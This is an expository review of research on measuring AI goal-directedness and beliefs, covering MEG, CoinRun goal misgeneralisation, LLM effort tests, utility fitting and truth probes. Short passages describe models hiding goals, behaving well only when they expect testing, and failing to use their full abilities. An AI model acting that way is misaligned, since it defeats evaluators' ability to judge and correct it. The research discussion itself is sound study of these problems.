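For cases where an investigator suspects that a system has a goal but does not know what it is, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. This is easy for the mouse, which can only favour getting the cheese, favour not getting it, or be indifferent. In larger environments, they represent the utility function with a small neural network and adjust the network to fit the behaviour. This search may miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

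The investigator still has to choose what the possible goals are about. If they can be about the system's own actions, every system that never acts randomly gets the maximum score, since its goal could always have been to do exactly what it did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to score a language model on goals about the text it outputs. A more informative test would use goals about something the text affects, such as whether a program runs.

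Both versions of the measure were tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff that runs along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30 percent chance of pushing it an extra square upwards. The agent gets 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the best policy for each version. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 nats (about 1.44 bits each) with one square to 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. When the researchers instead searched for the goal that best fit the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always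 headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the true one did. The highest-scoring goal therefore isn't necessarily the one the agent was built to pursue.

In the other experiment, the agent made random moves at various rates. At a rate of 10 percent, the true goal scored only 2.4, while the best goal that the search found scored 26.1. The gap probably arises because MEG models serious mistakes as much rarer than harmless ones, whereas an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off the cliff as to make a small detour. Orseau and colleagues assumed that all wrong moves are equally likely, which would have suited this agent better. An investigator who assumes the wrong kind of mistake can therefore badly underestimate how well the true goal explains the behaviour.

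### When the mouse's moves make no difference

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that MEG gives strange results when a goal is out of reach. In their first example there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and MEG cannot distinguish wandering at random from pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition, as it stands, counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

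The formula does not give this result. Without cheese, the mouse gets −1 whichever way it goes, so the goal hypothesis gives each action a probability of one half, whatever the value of *β*. Even a mouse that always turns left scores log₂ ½ − log₂ ½ = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that 0 is also the highest score available here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But the scores are equal only because none of the behaviours provides any evidence of a goal.

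A hungry mouse might still search an empty corridor, and we could not tell from its score of 0 what it was looking for. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since they take a low score to mean a lack of evidence, not necessarily the lack of a goal. The solution is to test the mouse in other corridors. If half of them contain cheese and the mouse always goes to it, its score over all the corridors is 0.5 bits.

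The next example replaces the mouse with a stone. A stone can do only one thing, so *k* is 1, both hypotheses give its behaviour a probability of 1, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle this case, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect.

In the third example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. Every policy earns the same utility, so the goal hypothesis again gives each move a probability of one half, and the score is again 0. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proof covers this case, since one could describe the two moves as leading to different states that happen to have the same utility. Their doubt is reasonable for the theorem as stated, which requires that the moves have no causal influence on the utility, but the proof relies only on every policy earning the same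 utility.

The result changes if the investigator treats falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes. A mouse that always falls in from the left then scores 1 bit for the goal of doing so. The formula therefore gives sensible answers in all three cases once someone has listed the possible outcomes, but it does not help decide which outcomes to list.

### Cheese, yellow things and coins

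Rajcic and Søgaard give more weight to this second problem, which they call granularity. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not be satisfied with cheese it could eat only tomorrow. They see no general way to tell whether a system's goal is a certain set of conditions or the same set plus one more.

MEG cannot separate two goals that always favour the same action. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the corridor, the goals of reaching cheese and reaching something yellow get the same score. An investigator can separate them by adding trials in which they favour different actions. Suppose half the trials now have white cheese on one side and a yellow block on the other, and the mouse always goes to whatever is yellow. Over all the trials, the yellow goal scores 1 bit, while the cheese goal scores 0 because it predicts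 the right move only half the time.

Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a trained network in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still got past the obstacles competently, so a loss of skill does not explain why it missed the coin.

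In the training levels, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predicted the same behaviour, so no analysis of those levels alone could have shown which was right. Moving the coin provides strong evidence against the coin hypothesis. The agent might still have had either the goal of reaching the end or merely a habit of running right, which Orseau and colleagues would call a device. Levels that end on the left would help distinguish the two.

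As Rajcic and Søgaard say, one can always think of a further distinction that the trials have not yet tested. But this is equally true of people, and an untested distinction matters only if it affects what the investigator wants to predict. For example, the developer of a coin-collecting agent needs to know whether it will ignore coins in new levels, but may not need to know whether it would also collect buttons.

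### Two mice

MEG is harder to apply when there are several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can each smell the cheese and observe the other's choice. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. They argue that MEG's causal models, which describe one agent in an environment, cannot represent choices that depend on each other. Game-theoretic models can, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

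Part of the difficulty comes from the example's setup, because two mice that move at the same moment cannot also respond to each other's moves. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, neither choice depends on itself. An investigator can then hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat that mouse as part of the environment, and score the other. A bluff would count as goal-directed if it improved the bluffing mouse's chances of getting the cheese later.

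The objection is stronger when the other agent learns, because a score obtained against one fixed rival may not apply once the rival has adapted. Calculating MEG also requires being able to run different policies in the environment, so one would need to know how the rival would react to behaviour it has never seen. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable in large environments even without this complication. The calculation is probably not feasible at present for an AI system that deals with people all day.

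### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right that no single number expresses how goal-directed a system is. The score depends on which outcomes, situations and types of mistake the investigator considers, and these choices matter according to the papers on both measures.

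Two investigators who make the same choices, such as how to model an agent's mistakes, will get the same score from the same behaviour, even if they disagree about whether mice have goals. There is no known rule for converting between scores based on different choices, as there is for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Some conclusions still hold when the choices change. For example, the claim that the CoinRun agent did not reliably seek the coin is likely to hold under almost any reasonable model of its mistakes.

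Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe AI agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without trying to detect or define goals. This may be a good way to discover dangerous behaviour. But to say that an agent persists, an observer has to specify what it persists in doing, and so still has to decide how to describe its goal.

### Whether language models do their best

A low MEG score can mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it is bad at achieving it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their formula compares what the model achieves with what it could have achieved:

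GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Towers made from random blocks average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.2 cm, and they could have averaged 16.6 cm if the model had measured the blocks as well as it can. The model achieved 1.2 cm of a possible 1.6 cm improvement over random, so its score is 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 by doing its best. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

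Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately to find out what a model can do. In the tower task, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and every measurement contained a random error. The model could measure each block any number of times. In a separate test, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded how far off it was. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest to build a tower. The average height of these towers was their estimate of what the model could achieve.

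The study used four tasks. The first was the tower task. In the second, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while 20 percent of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The fourth combined building with measuring. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the tasks in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each version.

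Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose which towers to build, so they scored lower.

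To test whether long conversations simply make models less accurate, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what it could do.

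These results meet some of Campbell and Fiske's requirements. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. They ranked in a similar order, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on two further measures: how willing they were to rebuild a fallen tower, and how many measurements they took when estimating a single height. Their order on goal-directedness also differed from their order on performance. But every task involved stacking blocks, so the agreement may partly reflect how the models deal with this kind of problem. Everitt and colleagues think an ideal test would use hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas. Developers have also released much more capable models since then, so the ranking is of little use for judging current systems.

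It is also unclear whether the missing effort shows a weak goal. Knowing when to stop measuring is a skill that the separate tests may not have captured. Or the model may have been pursuing another goal at the same time. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block twenty times. A low score would then show that the model was only partly directed towards the goal in its instructions, and perhaps quite strongly directed towards finishing.

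### Fitting preferences to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had put in the instructions. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and counted the answers.

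They then tested whether one utility function could explain a model's choices. In the statistical model they used, which takes its name from the same Thurstone who built the scale of attitudes towards the church, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ(x)* and a variance *σ²(x)*. The probability that the system prefers *x* to *y* is:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ(x)* − *μ(y)*) / √(*σ²(x)* + *σ²(y)*) )

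The function Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the system chooses the outcome with the higher average 84 percent of the time.

The models could have failed this test, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and most possible patterns of choice would not fit any utility function. More capable models made choices that fitted one better. The largest models' preferences formed a circle (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples, compared with 25 percent for purely random preferences. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

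Mazeika and colleagues infer that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". For example, they say OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such preferences if asked directly.

A common worry about such findings is that language models often change their answers when the wording or layout of a question changes. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the request, changed the option labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of code. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes.

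This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence for the controversial comparisons. Any sensible ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid impact, and many such easy cases can produce a high correlation even if the order of similar outcomes keeps changing. The variations also kept the forced choice, which has no option for rating two lives as equally valuable. Equal value can only show up as the model choosing each about half the time, so a slight tendency in one direction, whatever its cause, is counted as a preference.

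The method of calculating exchange rates can magnify such a tendency. The researchers fitted the curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in *b*. When *a* is 0.1, meaning that the model's choices depend only slightly on the number of lives, a difference of 0.23 in utility gives a rate of about 10 to 1. That rate could therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a lack of sensitivity to numbers. The result would be more convincing if the model made the same trade in a realistic task, such as allocating medical supplies.

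### What else can look like a goal

An automatic door that opens whenever someone approaches, and otherwise stays shut, scores 1 bit on MEG for the goal of letting people through without wasting heat. The mouse that always finds the cheese gets the same score. Because MEG compares the goal only with random behaviour, any reliable mechanism with a useful effect can score highly. Orseau and colleagues would compare the goal with a simple rule, such as "open if the sensor detects something", which would describe the door's behaviour at least as well. This check is weaker for a large network, since the rule that describes it may be too complicated for anyone to write down.

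A malfunction can also look like persistence. Everitt and colleagues counted repeated measurements as a sign of persistence. But they noticed that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output, so they used the median number of measurements to limit the effect of such runs.

Behavioural measures also have trouble separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can influence a later outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. An employee who works only for the salary may therefore look just as eager to please the boss as one who cares about the boss's opinion. Telling them apart would require separating the two outcomes, for instance by guaranteeing the salary whatever the boss thinks.

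A goal inferred from a language model's behaviour may belong to a character the model is playing. If a user asks a model to play a ruthless businessman, its choices may be consistent enough to fit a utility function well, but the function describes the businessman. Similarly, the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found could be those of the helpful assistant that developers trained the model to portray. Whether portraying such an assistant differs from having its preferences is part of the original question, but a tester can check whether the preferences remain when the model plays someone else.

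Sometimes a system has a goal that its behaviour does not show. It may be unable to achieve the goal, or it may act on a false belief, like a mouse that goes left because it expects to find the cheese there. It may also have a reason to hide the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of the model's activations. In every test it recognises, a system that behaves well only because it expects to be tested will score as high for the intended goal as a system that has that goal.

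## Measuring beliefs from behaviour

Some researchers measure a language model's beliefs in the simplest way, by asking it questions. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) counts a model as believing a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked about it directly. A chatbot can meet this standard even if nothing else it does fits the claim. The paper acknowledges that the result is only as convincing as question-answering is as a measure of belief.

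It is hard to infer a system's beliefs from its choices because, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out, different beliefs combined with different preferences can explain the same choice. For example, a doctor who orders a test for kidney disease may think the disease likely, or may think it unlikely but dread missing it. An investigator can reduce the ambiguity by telling the model how bad each mistake would be and asking many questions about the same unknown fact. If the model has a belief about that fact, its answers should be consistent with one another.

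Smolin and Wilder (2026) based a test on this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They inferred a single number from some of a model's answers about a case, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's other answers about that case. The test fits interpretationism, but they do not claim that interpretationism is correct.

### One number for sixteen answers

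Their statistical model gives each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. For a patient who may have kidney disease, a *z* of 0.2 means that the language model acts as if the chance of disease were 20 percent. The researchers infer *z* from the answers, much as a teacher might infer a pupil's ability from several exam marks. Each answer depends on *z* and on chance, and the chance part of each answer is independent of the others, so *z* has to account for everything that the answers about a case have in common.

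This requirement rules nothing out unless there is also a limit on how the answers may depend on *z*. Since *z* can have any number of digits, its first sixteen binary digits could store sixteen yes-or-no answers, and the rule for the fifth question could be "read the fifth digit". Such a number could reproduce any behaviour, however erratic, but nobody would call it a degree of belief. MEG becomes useless in a similar way when the possible goals include doing exactly what the system did.

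Smolin and Wilder therefore require every yes-or-no answer to follow one simple rule:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β × logit(*z*)

Here *a* = 1 means that the model takes the action, such as recommending a screening test. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. Each question has its own α and β, which are the same for every patient. Because β must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −α/β. This value of *z* is the model's threshold for the question, and β determines how sharply its behaviour changes there.

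For example, suppose the threshold is 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and β is 2. If *z* is one third, the odds are 1 to 2, twice those at the threshold. The rule raises this ratio to the power β, so the odds of acting are 4 to 1 and the model acts 80 percent of the time. If *z* is one ninth, the odds are half those at the threshold and the model acts 20 percent of the time. With a β of 10, it would act 99.9 percent of the time in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second, which is close to a strict cutoff.

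When a question asks for a probability, the rule requires the model's answers to average *z*, which puts the hidden number on the ordinary probability scale. The researchers also tried giving each case two hidden numbers and letting the answers follow more flexible curves, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

### A threshold, a cost and a bet

The study had three domains with 500 cases each. In one, a language model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, it read descriptions of two versions of a social science experiment and judged whether the first would produce a higher average response than the second. Nine models,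 from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 questions about each case.

Three questions asked how likely the unknown fact was, once as a number, once as a choice between ranges, and once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another asked for a decision without further guidance, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve formed four matched triplets. The questions in a triplet describe the decision differently but call for the same choice, as this one does:

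| Wording | If the chance of disease is 40% | If the chance of disease is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | 40% is above the threshold: screen | 20% is below it: don't screen |
| Missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy person | Average cost is 0.8 without screening, 0.6 with it: screen | Average cost is 0.4 without screening, 0.8 with it: don't screen |
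| A bet gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not | Average result is +0.2: accept | Average result is −0.4: decline |

In general, a bet that gains *r* points with probability *p* and otherwise loses 1 is worth accepting on average if *rp* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). The same calculation applies if missing a case is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary screening. Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for *r*, giving thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent. These thresholds apply only to an agent that judges bets by their average result. A cautious agent might sensibly decline a bet slightly in its favour.

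### How well the number predicts

The researchers fitted α and β for each question on most of the cases and tested their predictions on the rest. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower, though these models' choices still tended to follow *z* weakly.

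For these predictions, the researchers had already seen the model answer the same question about other cases. In a harder test, they withheld one wording entirely. They gave all three wordings the same α and β, and added the threshold τ that the instructions imply:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

The researchers could then fit the rule to thresholds and costs and use it to predict bets. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and in the hardest test they changed wording and domain together. The predictions became much worse for weaker models but remained highly accurate for the most capable ones, with concordance close to 1 and roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation accounted for. This accuracy is better evidence of a degree of belief than the main result, because a system with a separate habit for each wording would not be expected to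 behave so predictably in a new one.

An investigator may not need to ask all sixteen questions. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive success of all the other answers together. If those answers gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.5, the stated probability would give at least 0.86. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

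Weak models were also sensitive to framing. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction about thresholds. Such a model might state a probability of 60 percent and still decline a bet that pays 2 to 1. Smolin and Wilder do not infer that it has no beliefs, because within each wording it is still more likely to act when *z* is higher. The same degree of belief may therefore guide all its choices, even if the model acts on it inconsistently. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

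The gap between weak and strong models may be even larger than it appears. The analysis excluded every case where the researchers' software could not read all sixteen answers. This removed 37 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but under 1 percent for either GPT-5.6 model. A model that fails to follow the answer format may well be erratic in other ways too.

### Different reasoning, different answers

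Because a language model picks its words partly at random, it can reason differently each time it considers a case. To see how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning without asking it for a number. They then continued each passage in five separate conversations and asked for a probability in each, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

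The reasoning affected the answers. Those that followed the same passage were more alike than those that followed different ones, and the shared passage typically explained about half of the variance within a case. For example, in one Werewolf game, five estimates could all be high after a passage focused on a player's evasive remarks, but all low after a passage in which the same remarks are interpreted as shyness.

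For each case, the researchers also asked all sixteen questions after each of twenty passages. An answer was generally easier, and sometimes much easier, to predict from other answers that followed the same passage than from answers that followed a different one. Answers from a different passage still had some predictive value, so instances of one model seem to start with similar views and diverge as they reason. This bears on whether a belief would belong to the model or to the instance. It may also explain some of the inconsistency between a chatbot's conversations, since two people who know the same facts can likewise reach different conclusions after thinking separately.

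### When statements and choices come apart

In several other studies, language models look less coherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which Wilder co-wrote, tests whether a stated probability contains everything a model has worked out about a case. If it does, among all the patients to whom a model gives a 30 percent chance of heart disease, those it then diagnoses with the disease should have it no more often than the others. If they have it more often, the model's choices contain information that is missing from the stated probability.

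Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four medical tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5, asking for probabilities and choices in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of task and model failed, though most of the failures were small. Knowing the choice as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15 percent on average for Llama, and by 5 or 6 percent for the others. As the stated risk rose, the choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction in nine combinations and clearly failed to do so in one.

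Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, report larger gaps. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's probability and let it bet up to $100 on either side. A bettor who gives an event a 40 percent chance should bet on it if the market's probability is 25 percent, because the bet costs less than the bettor expects it to pay. When the event was a fair coin landing heads, six of the seven models always picked the right side. On the real questions, no model did so more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often picked the wrong side in a majority of cases.

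The models did not bet at random, since their choices of side correlated at around 0.9 between two versions of the task with different instructions about risk. The market price is itself evidence, but learning from it cannot fully explain these choices. If a model estimates 60 percent, is shown a price of 40 percent and revises its estimate to 50, it should still bet on the event. To bet against the event, it would have to abandon its first estimate, not just move it towards the market price.

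In two further experiments, the models did better but were still unreliable. When less confident, most tended to search more often and to give up an answer more readily if a user challenged it, but these tendencies were mostly moderate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap between confidence and behaviour. The models' stated confidence was informative, yet they kept answering when mistakes carried heavy penalties. They would have done better if someone had used their stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold.

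Pal and colleagues suggest that the models may have no fixed inner confidence or that researchers may be measuring it badly, and they think both explanations probably contribute. There is some evidence for bad measurement, since confidence estimated from how often a model repeats an answer matched its actions better than the confidence it stated. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, raises a related doubt. A reported confidence of 90 percent may reflect how firmly the model has settled on an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

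### Responding to evidence

Beliefs should also change with new evidence according to Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim before the evidence by how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model gives a 10 percent probability that a patient has a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. It also gives an 80 percent probability of a positive test in people with the disease and 20 percent in people without it. A positive result should then multiply the odds by four, to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31 percent. If the model gives 50 percent instead, its estimates are inconsistent.

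*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for language models to take account of evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb learned in training, but the rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. The example shows how this can happen. If the test result really occurs in 90 percent of people with the disease and 10 percent of people without it, the model's answer of 50 percent was right, even though the figures it gave for the test were wrong.

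The format of the questions also matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities a model states in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, though stronger models mostly obey the rules within a single dialogue. Even recent models did not update their probabilities accurately without written reasoning. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that, among models that had been through only the first phase of training, larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' theorem more closely.

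### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. A model that wrongly arrives at 50 percent in the example above could still act on 50 percent under every wording. It would fail a test of Bayesian updating, but one number would predict all its decisions. Yamin and colleagues found something similar when they checked whether a model's overall estimate equalled the average of its estimates for patient groups, weighted by its estimate of how common each group was. Models that did well on the tests of choices did not necessarily do well on this one.

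A model can also fail the test of whether a stated probability contains everything even though *z* predicts its choices well. This would happen if the model rounded its stated probabilities to the nearest 10 percent but acted on a finer estimate. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check on *z* itself, which draws on all sixteen answers, and found that the decisions of highly capable models contained very little information about the truth beyond what *z* provides.

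The betting results are harder to reconcile, because Smolin and Wilder found that strong models accept and decline bets much as their stated probabilities would suggest. Smolin and Wilder offered a simple bet at fixed odds, while Pal and colleagues asked the models to choose a side and an amount against a price that reflected other people's opinion. Pal and colleagues also used older models, which may explain part of the difference. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models in their study, so greater ability may not be enough to make a model consistent. Testing current models in the prediction market would help show whether the difference comes from the models or the task.

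### A risk score would also pass

Doctors sometimes use risk scores, formulas that turn a patient's age, weight and medical history into a probability of disease. With a few lines of added code, such a formula could print the probability on request and recommend screening if it is above the threshold in the question. The code could convert costs and betting odds into thresholds with the formula 1/(*r* + 1). Few people would say that this program believes a patient is ill, but the probability it prints for a patient would perfectly predict all its decisions about that patient, including those in a wording that the investigators had withheld. The program would also pass Yamin and colleagues' test, because the patient's details affect its choices only through that probability.

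If they are right, predicting many answers from one number is not enough for belief in the ordinary sense. In Carnap's terms, the proxy question is exact and fruitful but less similar to the original question than it first seems. Looking inside the program would not remove the difficulty, because the program does contain a number that represents the risk and determines what it recommends. But it lacks everything else that usually goes with such a belief. A doctor who believes that a patient has kidney disease, for example, expects certain blood results, is surprised by normal ones and avoids drugs that harm the kidneys.

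An interpretationist can reply that the program does have a belief, though a very limited one. Dennett was willing to credit a chess machine with beliefs, which suggests that this is not absurd. An interpretationist can also reply that a short rule already predicts everything the program does, as with the automatic door, whereas nobody has a comparably short description of a large language model. Researchers could test how strong this second reply is by fitting a simple formula to the patients' details and checking whether it predicts the language model's decisions as well as *z* does. If it does, the language model is behaving much like a risk score on this task.

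The interpretationist's best reply is that the language models' abilities are broader than the risk program's. The program can handle bets only because a programmer wrote the conversion, whereas the models worked from ordinary English in three unrelated domains. But all sixteen questions about a case concerned the same unknown fact, so the study only partly tested this breadth. Researchers could also ask what else would be true if the patient had kidney disease, or supply an unexpected laboratory result in the middle of a long task, and the risk program would immediately fail either test. Smolin and Wilder say that the next step is to go beyond one-off decisions.

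Asking about two diseases in the same patient would also help, because the hidden number might reflect how ill the patient seems in general, like the general impression behind the schoolchildren's ratings of one another. If the number that predicts decisions about kidney disease predicts decisions about asthma equally well, it is not a degree of belief about kidney disease.

Smolin and Wilder told the models to give their reasoning before every answer. A strong model may write that the risk is about 15 percent, note that this exceeds the 10 percent threshold, and recommend screening, as the risk program does. An interpretationist would not object, since people sometimes decide this way too. A representationalist would want to know whether the activations already contained an estimate before the model wrote the number.

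## Looking for beliefs inside the network

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find out whether it had an estimate before it wrote one down. The proxy question here is whether the network internally marks claims as true, false, or more or less likely, and uses those marks to determine what it writes.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a practical reason for looking inside. Economists can pay people to reveal their beliefs. Under one common scheme, a forecaster who announces a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 percent can expect 79 cents for saying so, but only 75 cents for claiming 90 percent. Nobody can pay a language model, and it might not care about money anyway, but researchers can record all of its activations,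 alter any of them, and return the model to the same starting state as often as they like. The argument about payment has weakened since 2024, because strong models turn out to take hypothetical bets largely in line with their stated probabilities, but the argument about access still holds.

### Probes trained on true and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell trained some of the first truth probes in 2023. They assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics, about half of them true, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They ran the statements through OPT 6.7b, a language model from Facebook, and trained probes to tell the true ones from the false ones using the model's activations. To check whether the probes generalized across topics, they trained them on five topics and tested them on the sixth, where the probes did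 fairly well.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and got accuracies between 69 and 97 percent. But hardly any of the statements contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of them, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again. The ranges below cover the three layers they examined.

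| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The results in the last column are the most damaging. For these, Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on the original version of every test statement and on several hundred negated statements about the other topic. The training data therefore included "The earth orbits the sun", labelled true, and examples of negation, yet the probes did little better than guessing on statements like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

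The scores below 50 percent suggest that the probes often rated a negated sentence as if it were the original. A probe that classified about 82 percent of the original facts correctly and was unaffected by the word "not" would classify only about 18 percent of the negated ones correctly. The actual probes scored between that figure and chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found some feature that accompanies truth in simple sentences, but not truth itself. The network might still have contained a representation of truth that these probes did not detect.

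### A probe trained without labels

Azaria and Mitchell's method needs people to label the training statements, so it can only use claims whose truth is already known. Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in 2022. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs of statements, where *x*⁺ affirms something and *x*⁻ denies it. The probe gives each statement a number *p* between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe to make the average of this quantity over all pairs as small as possible:

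loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is 0 when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss can be calculated without knowing which statement in the pair is true.

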